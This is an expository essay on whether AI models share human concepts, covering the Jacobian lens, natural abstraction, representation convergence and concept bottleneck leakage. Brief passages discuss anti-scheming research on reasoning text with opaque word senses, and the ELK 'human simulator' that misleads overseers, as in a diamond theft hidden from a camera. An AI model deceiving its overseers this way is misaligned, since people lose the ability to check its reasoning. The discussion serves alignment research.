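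### What a model can put into words

Asking a model what a word means is useful only if the model can report the relevant part of its own activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which parts a model can report, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions in the model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

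Take the activations h at one layer. If they change slightly, the activations at the final layer change too, both at the current word and at the words that follow. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each final activation changes in response to each change in h. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer. The model already has a matrix W that converts its final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the method calculates

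scores = W · J · h

and lists the words with the highest scores. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, regardless of how the model happens to use it in one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. Since each word has its own direction, they can also exchange one word for another inside the model and see what changes.

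When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed the word "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model had used the concept to reach its answer.

The researchers then tested how much of a concept the model can report. They recorded its activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a word-based part, which was the closest match they could build from 16 of the lens's word directions, and a remainder. The word-based part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but it had almost all the influence on what the model said. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a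 sport, without naming it. When the researchers swapped the word-based part for that of another item, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did this in 5 per cent of trials, and that effect vanished when they stopped the change from spreading back into the word directions.

Variance measures how much the activations differ. It doesn't measure how much of the difference is knowledge, or whether people could describe it. The remaining 93 per cent may contain details of grammar and context, or facts about soccer that the model uses automatically, so the figure doesn't show that 93 per cent of the model's concept of soccer has no human name.

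To see what lies outside the reportable part, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the features of a sparse autoencoder. Excluding features that simply make the model say a particular word next, at most about 15 per cent were closely aligned with the word directions. Most of the others seemed to deal with syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the loop variable in code that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another to section headings in academic papers.

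Each of those features has a perfectly good description in English. What a model can report and what people can name are therefore two separate matters. A feature can be outside the model's reportable activity and still be easy for a researcher to label. (Some autoencoder features resist labelling altogether, and they raise problems of their own.)

What a model can report also depends on the task. To continue a passage with lines of even length, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. While it was only continuing the text, the lens showed no numbers, and altering the number directions did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the model answered "46". Altering the directions for numbers in the forties then changed its answer to "65". The model had been using the length all along, but it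 put the number into reportable form only when it had to report it or reason with it. A concept missing from the lens in one prompt may therefore appear in another.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares the reportable part to the thoughts people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the brain activity that keeps them breathing and upright. In language models, this part is organised around words. That could mean models do their flexible reasoning in human vocabulary, which would support the sceptic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models might do so because they can act only by producing words, which makes a format close to words convenient.

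However, the method is biased towards this conclusion because it searches only for directions that correspond to entries in the vocabulary. The researchers did find independent evidence that such directions matter. They identified the unspoken step in questions like the one about spiders without using the lens, then replaced it with an alternative. Replacing only the part made of word directions changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when they kept the word directions fixed. But the researchers had to know the unspoken step in advance, so every question had one that people can name, such as "spider" or "China". The experiment could not show whether the model takes other steps that have no name.

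Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss such steps. The basic lens can show only single entries in the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". They built an extended version with about 12,700 common words, which handles both, and another that produces short phrases. These versions can show longer names but don't help with concepts that have no name. The lens also sometimes lists words that the researchers cannot make sense of. They do not know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful results that they failed to understand.

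Those unexplained lists would be a sensible place to look for unnamed concepts. Researchers could collect activations that produce similar lists, check whether they occur in situations with something in common, and then change those activations to see whether the model's answers change in a consistent way. If they did, the model would be using something that the lens could detect but that the words in its lists don't identify.

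### Ordinary words in reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text to check what the model is doing. The check fails if the words do not mean what they appear to mean. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) documented reasoning text that used ordinary words in non-standard senses.

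Models may use such text to reach their answers. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved arithmetic problems. This hurt its performance much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text. If the model relies on a word in its written reasoning, a reader who misunderstands the word may misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

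A strange word might be filler that has no effect on the answer, a private label for a familiar idea, as "lack" is for brevity, or a name for something that no human word fits. Plug-in evaluation suggests a way to tell which. Researchers could replace the word with a proposed paraphrase, let the model continue from there, and compare its conclusions with those it reaches when they leave the word alone, delete it, or replace it with an unrelated word. If deleting the word doesn't change the conclusions, it is probably filler. If the paraphrase preserves the conclusions and the unrelated word does not, the paraphrase captures at least part of what the word contributes.

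To find out whether the sense is stable, researchers would have to paraphrase the word using one set of passages and test the paraphrase on another. If it still worked, that would suggest the word was an odd label for a familiar meaning. If every passage needed a different paraphrase, the word might have no fixed meaning, or one that people had not yet grasped. People could try to learn such a meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves, and then test themselves by predicting how the model would use the word in passages they had not seen.

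## Should capable models be expected to share human concepts?

People and machines may form similar concepts because they learn about the same world, but their concepts may also differ because they learn with different senses, memories and goals. A model that outperforms every person at a task might do so because it uses different concepts. If so, it can be hard to ask the model even a simple question.

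### Counting the objects in a bag

Someone might ask an AI system how many objects are in a bag. A person thinks in terms of solid things and might answer three. The system might instead store only the position and velocity of each particle or, more strangely, the strength of various fields at every point in the bag. Its description would contain no objects, but it would have enough information to work out the answer. For example, the system could count the groups of particles that stay together when someone shakes the bag.

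An ontology mismatch is a difference between the categories a model uses to represent the world and the categories people use. Physics alone can't resolve it. A bunch of grapes may stay together when its bag is shaken, but some people would count it as one object and others as thirty. The air in the bag is also made of particles, but hardly anyone would count it as an object. A correct translation from the model's categories into human ones has to account for how people use the word "object".

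Let s′ be the state of the bag in the system's terms and s its state in human terms. A translation is a function c that turns one into the other:

s = c(s′)

Here s′ might be a list of 10²⁵ positions, and s might be "an apple, a key and a coin". We would like the system to answer by using c, but another method gives the same answer in ordinary cases. The system can predict what a camera in the bag would show, then predict what a person would conclude from the video:

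direct answer = the number of objects in c(s′)

simulated answer = the number of objects a person would infer from the video

When the lens has a clear view, the direct and simulated answers are both three. If someone covers the lens with a photograph of an empty bag, the direct answer is still three, but the simulated answer is zero.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses as its main example an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake image in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the theft, and the problem is how to train it to report what it represents. The paper calls a system that does this a direct translator. A human simulator instead gives the answer a person would give. People can provide reliable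 answers only for situations they understand, and there the translator and the simulator agree, so the training data do not favour the translator. Where people make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

Training may produce the translator if it is simpler than the simulator, which is more likely when the AI describes the world much as people do. The translator then needs only a short rule for each human concept, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The rules get longer as the two descriptions of the world move apart. Christiano and colleagues imagine counting the people in a room with a model based on rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each change complicates the translation but leaves the simulator as it was, so the simulator may eventually become the simpler of the two.

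*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case in which the AI's model is a tidy network of probabilities and the main challenge is working out how it corresponds to the human's.

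"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that a real system is unlikely to think in atoms where people think in solid objects, but might predict the distant future from principles about whole societies that never mention what any individual believes or wants. The report's main concern is messy mismatches, in which the system's categories are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like categories to us at all. It looks for training strategies that would work even in the worst case, so a possible mismatch counts against a strategy even if the mismatch is improbable. The report explains well what a mismatch could do, but it is not evidence that current models have one.

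### Why learners might settle on the same summaries

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Their collisions soon make the position of any one molecule useless for predicting what happens outside the container. The amount of gas, its volume and its temperature remain useful, and together they determine the pressure on the walls. An engineer and a neural network predicting the effects of the gas from a distance would both benefit from tracking these three quantities and ignoring the details of individual molecules.

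The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, extends this reasoning to much of the world. If a short summary of a physical system captures nearly everything about it that is relevant to its surroundings, many kinds of learner should find that summary. An apple in the bag has around 10²⁵ atoms, but twelve numbers describing its position, its orientation and how both are changing provide much of the information needed to predict where it will roll. A model that started with particles would therefore benefit from forming something like the concept of an object.

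The argument works best if the learners have limited memory or computing power and need to predict the same things. A glassmaker who plans to melt down a bag of marbles, for example, needs to know their total weight and has little use for their number. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship essay from the University of Chicago, considers how well the argument applies to different kinds of concept. For tables and dogs, the features people already use may be the best way to recognise them, so a more advanced system would have little reason to use others. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to change, because people have replaced many of them since ancient Greece. Other concepts are useful only for a particular activity. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without chess, and an AI system may have activities of its own that call for concepts people lack.

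Wentworth writes in the 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that, if the hypothesis broadly holds, a strong AI's internal terms can express most human concepts accurately without an extremely long translation. This is a weaker claim than that the AI has the same concepts as people. A system that thought in terms of particles could still satisfy it if the translation was short enough.

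### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

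Comparing two networks' activations number by number would be meaningless, because the networks can differ in size and their units do not correspond. Researchers compare patterns of similarity instead. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model represents each picture as a point in one space, and a language model represents each caption as a point in another. For every picture and its caption, the researchers found the k nearest pictures and the k nearest captions, then counted how many items appeared in both lists:

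overlap = (items among the k nearest in both spaces) / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and averaged the overlap over all 1,024 items. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a sports car have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01. The researchers found that stronger language models tended to overlap more with vision models, and took this as evidence of convergence.

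A different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two spaces as a whole and gives most weight to the directions in which the data vary most. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA tends to rise with the size of the models even when their representations have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the score that unrelated representations get by chance. Deeper models raise it further, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two models, and deeper models have more pairs.

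To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They then set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time, and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with any negative result counted as zero. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

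Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Stronger models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest that models converge on neighbourhoods and not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

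Other researchers dispute how to interpret the contrast. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider the question of global convergence still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and the neighbour measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is risky to attribute the different results to scale alone.

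The result for neighbours has problems too. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. In a collection of 1,024, the picture nearest to a sports car might be a lorry, because the collection has nothing closer. A vision model and a language model can both pick the lorry even if they represent cars quite differently. With millions of items to choose from, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

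For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten neighbours was 0.135 in the original collection, or between one and two out of ten. In a collection of 15 million, it fell to 0.008. Most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers' filter had missed. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test alone does not explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model apparently group items into similar broad categories but differ on the details within them. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the shared neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues found were broad.

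Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer captions, of up to 500 words, would reduce the disagreement between vision and language models. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. On CKA, agreement between vision and language models then reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that compares the full ranking of distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. More detailed captions would probably not close that gap.

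The trend linking overlap to ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that the earlier trend did not continue on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. It predicted the recent models' overlap less accurately than their average overlap would have. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary language prediction.

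All of these tests compare models with one another. Two networks could agree on a grouping that no person uses, particularly if they have similar designs and learn from the same parts of the internet. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained settings were more alike than trained ones. Similar designs must account for some of the measured agreement, and the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe may account for more. To find out whether models share human concepts, researchers have to compare them with people.

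### Which picture is the odd one out?

A simple way to compare human and model concepts is to show people and models three pictures and ask which one does not belong. A model's answer is the picture left over after pairing the two it represents as most similar. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind project that used this test on many vision models. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

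These models have the concept of a cat, but they differ from people in which similarities count most. Lampinen and Greff note that a model may recognise hundreds of makes of car and still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

The DeepMind researchers tried to make models organise pictures more as people do. Psychologists had collected millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained directly on them would fit those pictures too closely and lose some of its other abilities. The researchers therefore froze a large vision model and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices. They used this adjusted model to make millions of new choices about a million different pictures, and trained other models on those choices.

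The trained models agreed with people much more often, including on a new set of odd-one-out questions. Their representations of pictures of two dogs moved closer together, and those of an owl and a truck moved further apart. They were also more uncertain about the questions that people took longer to answer. They got better at learning a new category from a single picture and at handling pictures unlike those in their training data.

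A small adapter on a frozen model was enough to produce human-like choices, so the model's activations must already have contained the necessary information in an accessible form. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for animals, vehicles and food. The improvement on other tasks is also encouraging, but people chose the categories in those tasks, which gave a more human arrangement an advantage. The adjusted teacher may also have passed on general knowledge, not just human judgement. Comparing students trained from the same teacher with and without its adapter would show how much the human judgements contributed.

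### Why concepts might diverge

A vision model learns from millions of still pictures, while people handle objects, get hungry and forget most of what they see. Koepke and colleagues borrow a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own *Umwelt*, or perceived world. A tick's consists largely of differences in temperature, and a bat's of echoes. On this view, a model trained on text and one trained on pictures would have partly separate worlds, and neither would match a human's.

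Training might also lead models to useful categories that human science would take much longer to find. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, that could cost much less to train than a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists might then rely on predictions whose basis nobody understood. But Christiano and colleagues also suggest that people might quickly recognise the right correspondence once they could examine the model, even if they could not have discovered it themselves. Something similar happened on a small scale with the retinal cues.

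Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, has argued most forcefully that AI concepts will diverge from human ones. In a 2022 list of lethal problems, which Wentworth quotes, he wrote that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and does not build its thoughts from human concepts. He thought it very likely that the contents of the language model GPT-3 would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see what its numbers represent. Wentworth interprets this as a rejection of natural abstraction, at least where it matters, and gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right.

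Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is much milder than the passage from 2022, as another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match human ones noticeably where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a weaker match for concepts about possible actions, and the weakest for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". A person judges this partly by effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them.

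Even concepts that depend on human nature may be useful to a system that deals with people. Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Yudkowsky, argued that treating people as if they were pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict their behaviour. A model that predicts human behaviour well would then represent human values fairly explicitly. By the same reasoning, it would need the human concept of "easy to understand" to predict which textbook a student will give up on, even if it never found anything difficult itself.

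Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has suggested that as models become more capable, their concepts first become more human and then less so. Evan Hubinger reports the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), stressing that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few measurements, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use rough substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer to people. Around human level the trend reverses, and models start to use concepts that are "crisp but now quite alien".

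Olah based the rising part of the curve on his experience with image models, such as finding InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The fall beyond human level was a guess. AlphaZero's chess concepts are the obvious place to look for that fall, but the trial with grandmasters did not settle whether those concepts are alien in this sense. "Human level" is also hard to place on a single curve, since a model can surpass people at one task and fall well short at another.

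*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies the curve mainly to theoretical and specialised concepts and doubts that legibility will fall for everyday ones such as "dog". Hubinger questions whether legibility will fall at all. He thinks the predicted fall depends on judging legibility by what an unaided person can understand, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand the models, or at least not fall far behind. If he is right, the curve describes how far models have moved beyond what people currently understand, and that understanding could grow.

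### Having a concept and deciding with it

Bushnaq and Yudkowsky could both be right, because a system could represent human concepts without its decisions depending on them. It might have an accurate model of what people find easy to understand and use it to predict what they will say, but choose its own plans by some other standard.

There is good evidence that models can represent many human concepts. Probes found familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero, and the DeepMind adapter recovered human similarity judgements from a frozen vision model. Language models could hardly write as they do without tracking many human distinctions.

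The evidence about decisions is more mixed. A language model's answer to the question about spiders' legs depended on a human concept. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs similarly but used different computations to turn those representations into answers. The representations were most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Similar representations are therefore a poor guide to how models decide. The finding doesn't show that any of the models used concepts that people lack, since two students can solve the same equation by different textbook methods.

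The human simulator needs an excellent grasp of human concepts because it has to work out what a person would believe after watching the video. It can discuss diamonds and thieves fluently while the part of the system that chooses plans relies on something other than those concepts. A model that gets better at representing human concepts may therefore also get better at giving misleading answers in human terms. Christiano and colleagues would count it as strong evidence that a model "knows" a fact if something in its computation tracked the fact and also helped the model perform well.

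Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how well an AI's terms can express human concepts, but both doubt that current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue a human goal, even if the goal has a fairly short translation into the AI's terms. In a comment apparently by Yudkowsky, the writer raises this doubt and guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lies there. Wentworth replies that little of it does, because he has the same doubt and places his hopes mostly in other methods. He thinks this is where he differs from many other people, some of them far more optimistic.

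Similarity scores cannot settle whether capable models share human concepts, because they do not test how a model uses its representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that such scores may reflect accidental correlations, and calls for tests based on what a model does with its representations in a task. For example, a warehouse robot might correctly say how many objects are in a bag. When it lifts the bag, it may rely on that number, or on some unnamed mixture of weight, stiffness and slipperiness. Researchers could alter the count in the robot's activations without changing the bag. If the robot changes its grip as well as its answer, the count affects how it lifts. If only the answer changes, the robot has the human concept but lifts the bag by other means.

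## What happens to a concept layer when the task depends on something unnamed?

A concept bottleneck model should prevent cases like the robot that counts correctly but grips by other means, because its answer has to pass through the named concepts. The design assumes those concepts contain all the information the task requires. When some is missing, the model may lose accuracy, carry the missing information inside the values of its named concepts, or pass it through a separate channel. The outcome affects what the labels mean and whether correcting them helps.

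### What the names leave open

Imagine a collection of photographs of four equally common bird species, A, B, C and D. Only A and B have buff wings, and only A and C hold their tails in a way that birders have no word for. Wing and tail together identify the species, but the concept layer has only one unit, labelled "buff wing".

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a set of concepts C incomplete for an answer Y when

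H(Y | C) > 0

H(Y | C) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer that remains when the true value of every concept in the set is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely species have two. Knowing whether the wing is buff leaves two equally likely species, so H(Y | C) is 1 bit and the set is incomplete. The same set would be complete for the easier task of telling the pair A and B from the pair C and D.

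Some of the remaining uncertainty may have nothing to do with a missing concept. If X is the photograph, the total splits into two parts:

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | C, X)

The first part is what the photograph reveals about the species beyond the named concepts. The second is uncertainty that the photograph cannot remove, for example when the tail is out of view. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a set of concepts complete when the first part is close to zero, which is the more useful condition here. Neither definition distinguishes a concept that has no name from a named concept that nobody put on the form.

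The result also depends on how people assign the labels. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the 112 concepts of the Caltech-UCSD bird dataset (CUB) as complete, because a simple classifier given the true labels identifies every species. But every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, and no two species have the same set, so the entropy of the species given the labels is zero. That doesn't show that the concepts capture what one has to see in a photograph, and the best concept-based model they tested identified only 71.8 per cent of the birds.

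### Strict layers and their cost

If the "buff wing" unit passes on only a yes or a no, the tail can't affect the answer. The model can only guess between A and B when a bird has buff wings, so its accuracy on those birds can't exceed 50 per cent.

Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 is the simplest way to make a layer strict. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose the minimal concept bottleneck model, which trains each unit to hold information about its own concept and nothing else. Training rewards correct answers and correct concepts as usual, but adds a penalty that, up to a constant factor, is

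γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the raw value of unit j, before the model converts it to a probability, and tⱼ is its target, which is 3 if the concept is labeled present and −3 if it is labeled absent. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Two buff-winged birds have the same target, so the penalty discourages any difference between their values. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which hides small remaining differences. If this worked perfectly, the unit's value would reveal nothing about the photograph beyond the concept's label.

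To measure the loss of accuracy, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some concepts. For the birds, they kept 12 of the 27 groups of attributes, chosen at random. An ordinary bottleneck model identified 77.6 per cent of the birds, a minimal model with a medium penalty 77.4 per cent, and one with the strictest penalty 73.5 per cent. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, they kept 20 of 85 attributes, and accuracy fell from 91.1 to 88.7 per cent under the strictest penalty.

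The loss was much greater on MPI3D, a set of images in which the model had to identify an object's shape from concepts that described other things, such as its colour. The ordinary bottleneck model scored 99.9 per cent and the strictest minimal model scored 24.9 per cent. The ordinary model's score is suspicious because concepts that reveal so little about shape could not have produced it by themselves.

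Almudévar and colleagues argue that the minimal model's lower accuracy should not count against it, since it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the named concepts. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the named concepts can do alone, but less reassuring for a hospital that needs the diagnosis. The loss is at least visible, and completeness scores are meant to measure it.

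### A wing value that describes the tail

Most bottleneck models do not round their concept values to 0 or 1. Suppose the "buff wing" unit gives 0.74 for species A and 0.71 for species B. Both values are above 0.5, so a user who checks the labels will find no mistake. But the part of the model that predicts the species can learn to answer A above 0.725 and B just below it. If the unit also gives 0.29 for C and 0.26 for D, the model can identify all four species, because the "buff wing" value also carries information about the tail.

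Training strongly encourages this. A common penalty for a concept that is present is −ln p, where p is the unit's value. The average penalty per photograph is 0.3216 if both buff-winged species get 0.725, and 0.3218 if they get 0.74 and 0.71. But the differing values can reduce the penalty for the species prediction from 0.69, the penalty for guessing between two species, to nearly zero.

Leakage can also arise without this incentive. Suppose species A holds its tail in a way that exposes more of its wing, so the unit's value for buff colour may be slightly higher for A than for B. A species predictor trained on the unit's exact values will learn to use this difference, but one trained on the true yes-or-no labels will not. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore uses models trained on the true labels, known as independent models, as examples with little leakage.

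Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by trying to recover the concepts they had withheld. For each one, they trained a classifier to predict it from the true labels of the named concepts, and another to predict it from those labels together with the layer's values. The improvement shows how much the values reveal beyond the labels. They then divided it by the total uncertainty about the withheld concept:

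uncertainty reduction = I(N; Z | C) / H(N)

N is the withheld concept and Z is the set of values in the layer. In the four-species example, the wing label gives no information about the tail and the exact value reveals it completely, so the result would be 100 per cent, compared with zero for a true bottleneck.

| Uncertainty reduction | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
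| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Strictest minimal model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

Shapes3D consists of computer-drawn scenes, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On three of the five datasets, the bottleneck model retained about as much information about the withheld concepts as a network with no concept layer. It also retained information that was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, for example, the layer's values removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. So the incentive to predict well can't be the only reason the layer retains extra information.

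The low figures for birds and animals may be partly due to the formula, which divides by the total uncertainty about the withheld attributes. Attributes tend to go together, so the named ones may already reveal most of the information about the withheld ones. The result is then small even if the layer leaks nearly everything that is left. On CIFAR-10, the strictest penalty reduced accuracy from 73.8 to 70.5 per cent but barely reduced the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images.

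The withheld concepts all had names and labels, because the classifiers needed labels to learn from. So nobody could run this test on the tail posture until they had learned to recognise it.

### Is leakage a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been wrong to try to eliminate leakage. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a task will require, so real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A model confined to an incomplete set has to ignore useful information, so an accurate model needs some other way for that information to reach the answer.

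The main evidence comes from CUB with its concepts reduced from 112 to 22. An independent model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, and a model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3 per cent. The second model recognised the 22 named concepts almost as well as the first, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models that differed only in their random starting points.

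This comparison is about a residual channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a kind of leakage. The additional units are separate from the named ones, so a user can see that they exist. This makes a residual channel less deceptive than a "buff wing" value that also describes the tail, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The similar weights are also weak evidence that the model relies mainly on the named concepts. Suppose five named concepts each add 1 to a species' score, and 500 unlabelled units each add 0.02. The named concepts would rank as the top five, but they add 5 in total, while the unlabelled units add 10. The ranking doesn't show how much the model depends on the unlabelled units, which presumably produced the increase of 26 percentage points in accuracy.

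Critics object that leakage makes the labels misleading. Almudévar and colleagues argue that if a unit holds more than its concept, the concept cannot fully explain the unit's value, and changing that value may change other things too. A birder who studied the four-species model would see that it distinguishes A from B by their "buff wing" values and might start looking for a slight difference in wing colour, when the real difference is in the tail. An unnamed concept that leaks is therefore harder to discover than one in an ordinary network, because the unit that holds it is already labelled as something else.

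Espinosa Zarlenga replies that users cannot fully reconstruct a prediction from an incomplete set of concepts, whether or not the model leaks. This conflates explaining why a label is correct with explaining why the model predicted it. A strict model cannot explain why a bird is an A and not a B, because it lacks the information to tell them apart. But its prediction depends only on the named concepts, so a user who has their values and the rule that combines them can reproduce it exactly. A leaky model is more accurate, but its predictions cannot be reproduced this way.

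A partial explanation can still be useful, as Espinosa Zarlenga points out, and experts often give them. The harm comes mostly from presenting a partial explanation as complete. A label such as "buff wing, and other things we have not identified" would be awkward, but it would show that the explanation is incomplete.

### Adding a channel for the rest

A residual channel gives the missing information somewhere to go. In the simplest version, often called a side channel or hybrid model, the species predictor receives the named concept values ĉ together with some unlabelled numbers z that the network calculates from the photograph:

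predicted species = f(ĉ, z)

In the four-species example, one such number is enough for the model to identify every bird, because the number can encode tail posture while "buff wing" remains a plain yes or no. But the design doesn't guarantee this division. The number could instead encode the species itself, and the model would then not need the named unit.

Instead of one number for a named concept such as "buff wing", a concept embedding model computes two long lists of numbers from the photograph, one to use if the wing is buff and the other if it is not. Both lists can also hold information about the tail, so a user can switch between them without erasing everything else the model has recorded about the bird. But this extra information is again stored under the concept's name. In the leakage test on MPI3D, concept embeddings removed 43.2 per cent of the uncertainty about the withheld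 concept, more than the ordinary network did.

Marcou and colleagues compared several designs on full concept sets and on reduced ones, which cut the number of concepts from 112 to 22 on CUB and from 85 to 9 on AwA2. Their own model uses 20 residual units. They also trained a simple classifier on the true concept labels to see how well the answer could be predicted from those labels.

| Accuracy | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
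|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model with rounded concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Model with residual units | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Classifier given the true labels | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 76.2% |

With the full sets, the three models performed about equally well. With the reduced sets, the strict model lost more than 20 percentage points on both datasets, while the two models with room for other information lost less than 6 on birds and about 1 on animals (AwA2). On AwA2, those two models also did much better than the classifier given the true values of all nine concepts, so they must have used information that those concepts do not contain.

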